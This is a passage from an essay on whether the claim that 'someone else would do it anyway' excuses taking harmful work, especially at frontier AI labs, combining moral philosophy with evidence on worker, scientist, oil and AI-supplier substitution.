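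In a second story, Jim, a botanist on an expedition, comes upon soldiers about to execute twenty captives in a small South American town. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

A utilitarian (a consequentialist who wants to maximise happiness) would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, though not obviously so.

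His explanation begins with the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill the captives, but Jim will not have made him do it. Pedro and the captain have plans of their own, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. A lab director would also be lying if he told the engineer that her refusal had forced him to hire somebody reckless.

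Williams used "integrity" to mean acting from the commitments on which a person has built a life. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be such a commitment. In the utilitarian calculation it is one preference among many, and he has to set it aside whenever someone keener wants the job. The plans of people he opposes would then determine how he spends his working life, which Williams thought an absurd thing to demand of him.

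Glover called the refusal to be the one who brings about an evil the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist's remark that lies might come into the world, but not through him. He objected that when people refuse in this way, others usually suffer for it. He also distrusted the feelings behind the refusal, since an atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday. And he thought we often wrongly infer from someone's admirable character that they made the right decision. If Jim could not bring himself to shoot, that would show a fine trait that was too strong in him.

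Williams replied that the charge of squeamishness treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant sensation, when George experiences it as the judgement that the work is wrong. Someone who wants to change his mind has to show that the judgement is mistaken. But this reply doesn't show that George is right, and the people the keener chemist's weapons would kill might reasonably ask him to reconsider.

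They also disagreed about the side effects of refusing. Glover hoped that a scientist's refusal would influence colleagues, while Williams thought George, the chemist in his example, was too obscure for that. Williams noticed that people accept very implausible side effects when those effects support the respectable answer. An eminent AI researcher who turns down a lab may well influence others, but a new graduate probably can't count on it.

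Williams did not settle why the two cases differ, but suggested it may matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him. The victims of George's research are hypothetical and in the future. The engineer is much more like George than Jim in this respect.

### Whether MacAskill's answers apply to AI

In defending morally controversial careers, MacAskill tries to answer the objections from harm and integrity. He has to show that a donor in a harmful job is different from a surgeon who kills one patient to give her organs to five others. He first argues that the people supposedly harmed may have no complaint. Sophie makes nobody worse off by taking the petrochemical job, so anyone at risk from climate change who understood her plan to donate would want her to take it, and MacAskill compares her to Jim. The hitman's target has no such reason to want a different killer, even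 one who gives the fee to charity.

Some jobs, such as the wheat trader's, change who suffers. For these, MacAskill relies on the harm being an unintended side effect. He compares a trader who does less damage than her replacement to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. He compares a trader who does as much damage or more to a bomber who destroys an arms factory knowing that some civilians will die, and he says that killing 100 civilians to save 101 other people would not be justified.

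The argument about Sophie partly applies to the AI engineer. If her presence makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone exposed to the risk gains and has good reason to want her in the job. But the argument only works if the person taking the job can ensure she does no more harm than her replacement would. Sophie can be fairly confident of this because a petrochemical company emits about as much whichever engineer it hires. The AI engineer would be risking other people's lives on a guess about how a stranger would do the job. Those people haven't agreed to this, and even Carlsmith, who joined a frontier lab, thinks no private company should impose such risks.

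A small mistake could do great harm. If she raises the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in a hundred million, she causes 80 deaths on average. Parfit made a similar point about nuclear engineers, who would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. She might save more than 80 lives by giving away her salary, but by MacAskill's own standard she would have to save many more.

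Sophie does good through her donations, and she can count the money. If the engineer relies on the worse-substitute claim, she does good only by being more careful than a substitute she has never met. If the substitute would have been just as careful, the engineer has done no good to offset any harm she adds by being better at the job.

In answer to the integrity objection, MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but replies that most people considering controversial careers are not like George, since many have no deep commitment against the work. This reply can't help the engineer, who needs an excuse only because she thinks the work is dangerous.

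MacAskill argues that other people have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company, but if her real aim is to limit climate change, she may achieve more by taking the salary and giving it away. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. This reply would fit the engineer if her deepest commitment were to reducing the danger from AI and the job did reduce it. But her case differs from Engels's because his work probably did little to strengthen capitalism, while she would spend her days building what she fears. George is in the same situation, and MacAskill does not claim to have an answer for him.

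He also considers the danger that a donor will absorb her colleagues' values and keep the money. She can guard against this by announcing her plans publicly or signing a legally binding deed to give. She can also try the career for a year or two, since returning to charity work is fairly easy. The engineer can't sign a deed to stay more cautious than her replacement would have been, and if she tries capabilities work for a year, she contributes to the harm during that year even if she then leaves.

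### Which moral views accept the excuse

Consequentialists accept replaceability as a justification for taking part, as long as they have counted the side effects. People who believe in a duty not to harm can reach the same conclusion through MacAskill's argument if everyone at risk is better off with the engineer in the job. Both arguments require that the engineer's replacement would be worse, because showing that refusal would make no difference only removes an objection to taking part.

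A stricter believer in that duty may think the engineer acts wrongly by accepting but deserves less blame than someone who creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Whether she does depends on what people are blamed for. In his 1988 draft, Parfit distinguishes a "Causal View", on which blame depends partly on the harm a person causes, from a "Kantian View", on which it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. On the Causal View, replaceability can reduce the engineer's blame even if she never thought about it, but on the Kantian View it can do so only if she knew about the substitute when she decided. Parfit favoured the Kantian View, and he did not think that two murderers each deserve half the blame.

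Replaceability does not matter to people who hold every contributor fully responsible, or who think nobody may help build a technology that could kill everyone. They would tell the engineer to refuse even if she were certain her replacement would be worse. Williams does not go that far, since he thinks what Pedro would do should count heavily in Jim's decision. But he does not think the other chemist's zeal should settle George's decision, and an engineer who has built her life around opposing dangerous AI could refuse for the same reason.

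## Evidence on how often and how fast others fill the gap

The engineer's 60 per cent chance of being replaced was an assumption, and replaceability can excuse her only if the true figure is high enough. Nobody has measured it for frontier labs. Economists have measured something similar in other fields by studying sudden losses of workers and scientists, and they have estimated what happens when an oil producer cuts production. A few AI companies have also publicly lost or given up a customer, so readers can see who took their place.

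### Workers who die suddenly

It is hard to learn about replacement from resignations, because people often resign from firms that were already shrinking. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because they are unrelated to how much the firm needs the work. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to find 33,983 full-time workers who died before 65. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, since a firm that expects a death can prepare for it. The firms were small, with 3 to 30 full-time employees, and the researchers matched each one with a similar firm where nobody had died.

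When a worker died, the firms did not always fill the gap at once. At the first annual count, about six months after a typical death, they were on average 0.34 workers short of the number they would have had without the death. A year later they were 0.12 short, and after that the shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the workers who died would have left by the first count anyway, so each death accounted for the loss of 0.87 of a worker by then. The firms had therefore made up about 60 per cent of the loss after roughly six months, by hiring an extra 0.40 workers on average and keeping staff who would otherwise have left.

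Filling the gap was expensive for firms, which paid the surviving colleagues about 0.6 per cent more in the following year. Over five years these raises totalled €4,241 per firm, or 13 per cent of the average annual pay of the workers who died. A firm that could easily hire a suitable stranger would have had no reason to pay its existing staff more. Jäger and colleagues use a model of how firms set wages to infer that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary. In surveys of employers, the cost of hiring and training is usually about a month's pay.

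These figures make the no-difference claim look weak over six months and fairly strong over three years, at least for staff numbers. But the researchers had no usable data on revenue or productivity, so they could not tell whether the new people got as much done. The typical worker they studied had served an apprenticeship at a firm of about 14 people, a very different workplace from a frontier lab.

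The study also applies better to an engineer deciding whether to quit than to one deciding whether to join. When a worker dies, the firm loses someone with years of knowledge about it. An engineer who turns down an offer doesn't have that knowledge yet, and the recruiter still has the runner-up's application, so the lab might fill her place faster than the German firms filled theirs.

The study measures the shortfall and the recovery only within each firm. When one of these firms hired a replacement, another employer may have lost a worker, but the study does not track the effects on other employers.

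### Scientists

In research, which is closer to the engineer's work, the replacements did something different from the people they replaced. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

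After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6 per cent more. The outsiders' contribution grew each year, and after five years it fully offset the co-authors' decline. These counts exclude the star's own papers, so the subfield could still be missing the work the star would have done.

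The outsiders mostly came from other fields and drew on a different literature. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. It seems that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure and came in once that figure had gone. Stars do not appear to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, but fewer outsiders came in where the star's close collaborators still influenced funding and publication.

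A prominent AI researcher may have the same effect on other people. If she leaves a line of capabilities work to slow it down, researchers who had avoided the area because of her may enter it with ideas she would never have tried, and five years later it may be more active than if she had stayed. In the earlier calculation, *k* would then be negative, because her presence had been holding back other people's work.

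Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that depend on very large teams and expensive equipment, such as particle physics. Frontier AI is also such a field. A biologist with a grant can take up the research question of a rival who has died, but an outsider needs a great many chips to train a frontier model.

Departments that lost several scientists at once did much worse. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the bombing of the Second World War affected scientific research in Germany. Losing 10 per cent of human capital (the scientists and their skills) lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely output typically varies. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital, such as buildings and laboratories, lowered it by 0.05. The dismissals still lowered output after the effect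 of the bombing had disappeared.

The supply of replacements explains why German firms recovered from a death within about two years and these departments did not recover from the dismissals. A firm that lost one worker could hire from a labour market full of similar people. The dismissals removed scientists from many universities at the same time, including some of the best, and nobody could legally hire them back, so the universities also lost much of the pool of possible replacements.

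An engineer who refuses a lab job on her own is like the single German worker. If a large share of the people able to do the job also refused, each would be harder to replace, so the chance that one engineer is replaced shouldn't be used to predict what a boycott would achieve. But Waldinger's figures probably overstate the loss to science as a whole, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. Engineers who move from one lab to another also take their work with them.

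### Discoveries made more than once

In scientific research, the person who would fill the gap may already be working on the same problem. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) reported on 264 cases in which two or more scientists had independently made the same discovery. Of these, 179 involved two scientists, 51 involved three, and two involved nine.

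Merton also examined about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses, and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned other people had made too. It had taken 30 other scientists to make them, several of whom were famous. Merton concluded that a genius is someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken many people to make them all.

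We can't estimate how common multiple discoveries are from a list of them, because the list leaves out every discovery that only one person is known to have been close to making. Merton argued that many of those would also have been multiples if other researchers hadn't dropped the problem when they saw a published answer. That is plausible but hard to check, because people rarely publish work they have abandoned.

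The existence of a second discoverer also doesn't show that the first made no difference. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and almost nobody noticed. In 1900, several botanists arrived at the same results within months of one another. Biologists had gone without the laws for 34 years, even though the rediscovery could count as strong evidence that someone was bound to work them out.

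AI companies have recently produced a much closer pair. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The statement, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture about which problems computers can solve efficiently, had been open since the late 1970s. If Anthropic had withheld its proof, mathematicians would still have had one by the end of the day.

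The problem had gone unsolved for over four decades, so until recently whoever solved it would have been very hard to replace. That changed once two companies had systems that could solve it. The time between their announcements may not match the time between their proofs, because a company with a finished result has an obvious reason to publish it when a rival does. A theorem is also easier to duplicate exactly than an AI model, because any correct proof settles the question, while a replacement model may be weaker, later or less safe.

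### Oil, coal and perfect substitution

People defend new oil wells much as they defend jobs at AI labs, by saying that somebody else would produce the oil. When a producer withholds a barrel, the price rises slightly, so other producers pump more and consumers use less. Other producers replace a share of the barrel equal to *e*ₛ ÷ (*e*ₛ + *e*d), with the elasticities of supply and demand defined as they were for jobs.

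Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, collected nine published estimates of the supply elasticity, which average 0.42, and 21 of the demand elasticity, which average 0.33. The formula gives 0.42 ÷ 0.75, so other producers replace about 56 per cent of the barrel. When the researchers drew pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times, the average share replaced was about 57 per cent. The share ranges from 32 per cent, using the lowest supply estimate and the highest demand estimate, to 82 per cent, using the highest supply estimate and the lowest demand estimate.

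No one has observed this replacement directly, because no one can trace an extra half barrel pumped by another producer somewhere in the world to the closure of a well in New Mexico. The estimate therefore depends on the elasticities and on the model being right. In the model, replacement would be complete only if consumers ignored the price altogether or producers were willing to supply any amount at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible.

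They also allow for some oil being dirtier than other oil, so their calculation is a worked example of the worse-substitute claim. From the well to the exhaust pipe, a barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, compared with 520 for an average barrel. Withholding an oil-sands barrel prevents about 350 kilograms if oil of average quality fills the gap, and about 280 if other oil-sands producers fill it.

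A producer of light oil, which causes 500 kilograms of emissions a barrel, might argue that dirtier producers would take over. If others replace 57 per cent of the withheld oil, their oil would have to cause more than about 880 kilograms a barrel for total emissions to rise. Even oil from the oil sands is well below that. So the producer can be right that the substitute is dirtier and still reduce emissions by stopping. Withholding a barrel lowered total emissions in nearly 99 per cent of the 1.53 million simulations that Prest and colleagues ran.

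The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land in the United States, once relied on an assumption of full replacement and lost in court. It had approved leases on four tracts in Wyoming that held about two billion tons of coal. The leases would keep open two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal from the tracts would release around 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 per cent of American emissions at the time. The Bureau said refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference because other mines would supply the same amount.

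In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Briscoe (2017) rejected this "perfect substitution assumption" on behalf of a federal appeals court. The Bureau had offered no evidence for the assumption, such as figures on how much coal other mines could extract or what they would charge, and the assumption was irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. A government forecast that the Bureau relied on elsewhere had projected that the country would burn 16 per cent less coal in 2030 if coal cost 52 per cent more.

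The Bureau had also written that the replacement coal would be more expensive, comply less well with environmental rules and leave more lasting damage. It made both the no-difference claim and the worse-substitute claim about the same coal, as the engineer did about the job. The worse-substitute claim undermined the no-difference claim, because power companies have a reason to burn less of the replacement coal if it costs more.

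The ruling is about what an agency has to show before it may rely on replacement, and Briscoe did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would have supplied. The ruling also had little practical effect, because the court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and mining had already begun on three of the four tracts. Still, an AI company that says a rival would do the same thing can also be asked which rival, how much it could supply, and at what price.

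### Google and Project Maven

AI markets often have only a handful of possible suppliers, and one customer may matter more than thousands of others. Average elasticities are therefore not much help, and it makes more sense to look at what the customer did next.

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

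The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Google kept working until its contract ended, so the military had nine months to make other arrangements, and other contractors were already involved. In December 2019 Business Insider reported that Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and police forces, had taken over Google's work. Maven then grew far beyond that work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and the following year the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

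This case supports the no-difference claim as far as the Pentagon is concerned. If Google's exit delayed Maven at all, the project still expanded, partly because many companies could train software to recognise vehicles in a video by 2018.

Google's own principles kept it out of weapons work for nearly seven years, until it dropped that commitment in February 2025. Protesting did very little to keep the technology from the military, but employees who wanted Google not to build it got most of what they asked for.

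It is harder to judge whether the substitute was worse. Palantir had no comparable objection to military work and faced no revolt of the same size, so there was probably less resistance inside the company to whatever the Pentagon asked for next. To show that more people were harmed as a result, we would need to know what Google would have refused to do if it had stayed. It might have refused very little, since its employees had already used their strongest threat.

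### Anthropic and the Department of War

Eight years later, the Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic much faster. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

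Negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which means that neither the armed forces nor their contractors may use Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department's classified network on 27 February, within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept. It also mentioned Anthropic's two concerns, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It barred the models from directing weapons independently wherever law or Department policy required human control. After heavy criticism, OpenAI amended the contract within days to say that the Department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

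Google, which had left Maven, was now one of the substitutes. The Information reported in April that it had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that Google's models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

The Department had a signed replacement in less than a day and a second within about two months, but removing Claude from its systems took much longer. In February, President Trump had allowed six months for the removal. When an appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the decision let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. The removal was evidently unfinished seven months after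 OpenAI's announcement, although lawsuits and budgets may have caused some of the delay.

Whether the substitutes were worse depends on how much the wording of the contracts matters in practice. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden some uses even if they were legal. Under a contract that permits all lawful purposes, only the law and the Department's own policies limit those uses, and a later administration can change the policies. If the Department never wanted any of the legal uses that Anthropic's terms would have forbidden, the new terms made no difference. Its refusal to sign Anthropic's version suggests that it at least wanted the option.

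Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude itself. According to Stanciuc's account of the ruling, these had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks government users requested. A supplier with looser restrictions would remove that obstacle, whatever its contract said about surveillance.

Anthropic's refusal had effects even though the Department still had access to frontier AI. OpenAI had to defend its terms in public against a rival's, and it strengthened them within days, which it might not have done if nobody had refused first. The dispute also reached the courts, where a judge in California held in August that one of two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to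 one.

Other AI companies have now seen what the government did to Anthropic after it refused, and some may accept terms they would otherwise have resisted. A full account of Anthropic's counterfactual impact has to weigh this harm against the concessions OpenAI obtained, and nobody outside the negotiations can say which is larger.

### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

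This was a poor test of replacement. Customers could use Anthropic's older models or those of its rivals, so anyone with ordinary work had some substitute immediately. Anyone who needed something only the two withdrawn models could do had to wait. Nineteen days is too short for a rival to train a new model in response, and a business that expects its supplier back within weeks has little reason to rebuild its software around another one. Most customers could cope for nineteen days, but that is only weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic withdrew from the market for good.

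The episode is more useful as evidence of what can block a substitute. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, OpenAI was free to take its place and had a large customer asking it to. In June, by contrast, the company best placed to fill the gap was dealing with the same government and could face similar limits. A rival's ability to replace you matters much less if the same obstacle can stop the rival too.

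### What raises or lowers the substitution chance

The number of capable rivals matters most when it is uncertain whether each will step in. Suppose each rival has a 30 per cent chance of filling a gap, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fills it is then about 66 per cent with three rivals and about 83 per cent with five. It rises more slowly if the rivals' decisions are correlated, as they would be under a shared regulator or if all of them bought chips from the same supplier. The count should include only rivals that are willing as well as capable. Many companies could have analysed drone footage in 2018, and the Pentagon needed only a few of them to agree.

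Scarce skill lowers the chance that someone else fills the gap, but it is hard to say by how much. In the German study, workers whose colleague died got a raise averaging €187 where few people nearby did that kind of job, and €122 where many did. This fits the idea that specialists are harder to replace, but the difference was small enough to be due to luck. The dismissals Waldinger studied are stronger evidence, though they involved a far greater loss than one person declining a job. The engineer would be safer asking how many others the lab has tried to recruit for the same post, and how long it took.

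A company can be fully replaceable to one customer and only partly replaceable to another because customers differ in how they respond to price. A small business that finds AI slightly too expensive can do without it, while an army that thinks its rivals are using AI will pay much more before it gives up. If the supply of AI responds to price as the supply of oil does, with an elasticity of 0.42, and the customer's demand elasticity is only 0.05, other suppliers replace about 89 per cent of whatever one of them withholds. With a demand elasticity of 0.42, they would replace half. A lab that holds back to reduce the use of AI will therefore have the smallest effect on customers who are determined to buy it.

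If only one lab knows a secret technique, nobody else can supply it immediately, but that lab may not know how close others are to finding it. Before 23 November, an outsider could easily have thought that a proof of VP ≠ VNP was years away. Competitors learn from a public refusal exactly what is on offer. OpenAI knew that the Department of War wanted a supplier because it was national news. A lab that quietly decides against a line of research gives competitors no such notice, so it may be harder to replace.

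Any estimate of the chance of substitution also needs a time frame. For the German firms, the chance was about 60 per cent after six months and close to 100 per cent within three years. OpenAI signed a contract within hours, but the Pentagon was still removing Claude seven months later. The time rivals take to reproduce a published AI model and the time labs take to fill posts are separate matters. In each case, the figure to use is the chance that a substitute arrives before the delay stops being useful.

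## Deciding whether to join a frontier lab

How much the engineer's choice matters depends on which job the lab has offered her. Frontier labs employ people to train larger models, sell them, protect them from theft and test whether they are dangerous. These jobs differ in how much harm they do and how easily the lab could hire someone else, so there is no single answer to whether someone should work at a lab.

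### Which jobs to avoid

The most detailed advice comes from 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation has since rewritten. In the original June 2023 version, 80,000 Hours judged that advancing AI capabilities in general was "probably harmful" because it leaves less time to reduce the risks. It advised people to avoid some jobs unless they felt very good about the lab's effect on the world. These included making the training of very large models more efficient and, with less certainty, marketing and fundraising. It also thought many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm, and that staff in safety research, internal policy or information security might reduce the risk.

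80,000 Hours' overall recommendation on joining a frontier lab was "it's complicated". It said it didn't know how jobs advancing AI capabilities fitted its own rule against seriously harmful careers. A careful lab might help prevent a catastrophe, and many moral views treat failing to prevent one as about as bad as causing it.

While preparing the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and their replies are published in full in *Anonymous advice*. Four advised against such jobs by default, and most of the others would accept them under some conditions. The replies show what people disagree about, but there are too few of them, from too selective a group, to show how expert opinion divides.

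The decision depends largely on how much one person adds to AI progress. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the total by a six-thousandth. Another wrote that AI talent is extremely concentrated, and that top researchers and engineers individually make large contributions to progress. Both could be right, because a six-thousandth is an average. If a few people do much of the work, most researchers add less than that and the best add far more.

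Seniority also mattered in other replies. One respondent thought that the benefit of what people learn in a junior technical job at a lab probably outweighs the harm their work does, but warned against jobs such as fundraising or building excitement about a lab's results. Another approved of capabilities work at large labs when it helps the labs trust one another, but thought that an employee with an idea that would bring human-level AI six months closer should probably keep it from the employer.

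80,000 Hours rewrote the review in 2024. When it posted the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, it said that events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies. It now advised against the vast majority of jobs at a lab, including design, sales and operations, unless you trust the lab's leadership and structures enough to want the whole company to succeed. It still recommended safety, governance and security jobs to people suited to them.

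In the new version, 80,000 Hours also rejects the replaceability argument for lab jobs. Like Todd in 2015, it points out that you would probably do the work better than the next candidate. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much. That last reason is the weakest, because leaving replaceability out of the calculation amounts to guessing that the chance of substitution is zero. 80,000 Hours also repeats its moral objection to doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway.

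The advice had changed little by May 2026, when Benjamin Todd, the co-founder who wrote the 2015 retraction, discussed lab jobs in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He still called the question complicated. He thought labs were among the best places for technical safety research, partly because they can put the results into their own products. But he wanted anyone joining for this reason to have a concrete plan and be able to explain why they could not carry it out elsewhere.

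### Who would take the job instead

Labs reveal little about their hiring. Anthropic publishes no acceptance rates, and the best available figure for its research jobs is an estimate of under 1 per cent on Leonstaff, a recruiter's blog. Such a low rate is not good evidence for the no-difference claim, because most applicants are not substitutes for the person who gets the offer. If the lab hires everyone who meets its standard, as Kuhn thought Jane Street did, declining an offer leaves it with one fewer employee, however many people applied. The engineer would learn more from knowing how many people passed every interview and were still turned away.

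The speed of hiring suggests that an engineer who joins a frontier lab may not be keeping out someone worse. According to BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, an analysis of 1,680 engineers' résumés, Anthropic hired 686 engineers in 2025, tripling the team, and another 455 by June 2026. A company growing that fast may hire an additional good candidate without turning anyone else away. The engineers had a median of about 12 years' experience before they joined, and only 50 had less than three. A junior engineer who gets an offer is therefore likely to have a more experienced runner-up.

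To support the worse-substitute claim, the engineer also needs to know how careful the runner-up is. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The runner-up for a job at Anthropic has probably faced similar questions. So a replacement who gives the risks no thought is least likely at the lab many safety-minded people would most like to join.

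The interview may not be a very good filter. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching, and Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. At a lab that doesn't ask such questions, the runner-up may well be less careful, but a careful employee there may also find it harder to get anyone to listen.

Few other people could fill the most senior technical jobs. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article about the competition for AI staff, quotes a headhunter who thinks only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge amount of data. When ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, began recruiting core researchers in earnest in 2024, its list of targets had only a few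 hundred names.

A lab that loses a candidate of this kind will probably try to hire from a rival. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). In the United States, recruitment data cited in 钟's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026) suggest that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. If the engineer turns Anthropic down, it may hire someone who now does similar work at OpenAI.

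Such a move gives the new lab knowledge, much of which the old lab keeps. Researchers learn which data, model sizes and training methods work, often from failed experiments that cost millions, and Wallstreetcn reports that they call this knowledge a "recipe". After Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, ByteDance quickly improved at building models that handle images and video, while the colleagues he left behind still knew much of what he knew. If the engineer comes from a rival lab, the recipe she brings adds to the harm of accepting. If the lab would otherwise hire somebody else from a rival, the harm from that person's recipe counts towards *g*, the harm the substitute would do.

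### What the pay offers imply

In July 2025, the press reported that Meta was offering top researchers as much as $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive confirmed Meta was making offers, and that an Anthropic co-founder called them cheap compared with the value the companies create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Ordinary lab staff are also expensive. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the monthly cost of each employee at over $100,000.

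The largest offers suggest that labs think their favourite candidates are very hard to replace, because a lab would have no reason to pay so much if the runner-up were nearly as good and would work for less. The labs could be wrong, but they know more about the runners-up than the candidates do.

宁 argues that a large part of this pay is defensive, because labs bid according to how much they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. If so, a researcher who turns down Meta and joins OpenAI may do little to slow the field as a whole. But if she refuses every lab, none of them gets her work, and the high pay is a reason to think her refusal would matter.

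Pay is a poor guide to how much of a lab's progress depends on one person. Suppose a training run costs $200 million and a researcher can make it 5 per cent cheaper. She saves the lab $10 million on that run alone, though the lab could complete it without her. The lab may therefore have good reason to pay her millions even if it could replace most of what she does. That 5 per cent still matters to someone worried about harm, because a small improvement to a very large and dangerous project can do more harm than all the work of a minor employee.

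Figures on staff turnover can make people look more replaceable than they are. In one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, by a count that 宁 cites, but the count doesn't measure whether the new hires were as good as the people who left. If Meta had thought they were, it would have had little reason to make the offers it did.

### A junior product engineer and a leading researcher

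Suppose a lab offers a junior engineer a job building features for its chatbot and a leading researcher a job running pretraining. 80,000 Hours thinks that work on larger and more efficient training runs speeds up dangerous AI the most, and that building applications speeds it up much less, though good products attract investment that pays for more research. The invented figures below reflect that difference.

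The junior would do 2 units of harm. The lab has a 95 per cent chance of finding a substitute for her, who would do the same amount of harm because the job leaves little room for caution. The researcher would do 100 units of harm. The lab has a 90 per cent chance of finding a substitute for her, who would get only 60 per cent as much done but cause 20 per cent more harm for the same amount of work, so *g* is 100 × 0.6 × 1.2, or 72.

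| Role | Harm if she accepts | Expected harm if she declines | Harm she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior product engineer | 2 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Leading pretraining researcher | 100 | 0.9 × 72 = 64.8 | 35.2 |

The researcher's job is 50 times as harmful as the junior's, but she adds 352 times as much harm by accepting it. The no-difference claim is close to true for the junior and badly wrong for the researcher, even though the lab is very likely to fill both posts. Even if the lab had only a 50 per cent chance of replacing the junior, the junior would add just 1 unit of harm.

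The researcher is right that her substitute would be less careful, causing 20 per cent more harm for the same amount of work. But the substitute would have to cause about 85 per cent more to do as much expected harm as she would.

She could also make up the difference by changing what her colleagues do, which would make *k* negative. If her seniority lets her insist on better testing, she might prevent some of the harm the rest of the lab would do. She would have to prevent 35.2 units more than her substitute would, which is over a third of the harm her own work does. The junior needs to prevent only 0.1 units to break even. She might do that by applying what she learns at the lab in a later safety job, if she takes one.

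These figures are based on the assumption that faster progress is harmful, but 80,000 Hours mentions a reason to doubt that it always is. If researchers slow down now while the supply of chips keeps growing, progress may be more sudden later, when models are more dangerous and people have less time to adapt. Someone who accepts this argument would put the researcher's harm well below 100, but only if they think it applies to the researcher's particular work, because many capabilities projects would do nothing to prevent a later jump.

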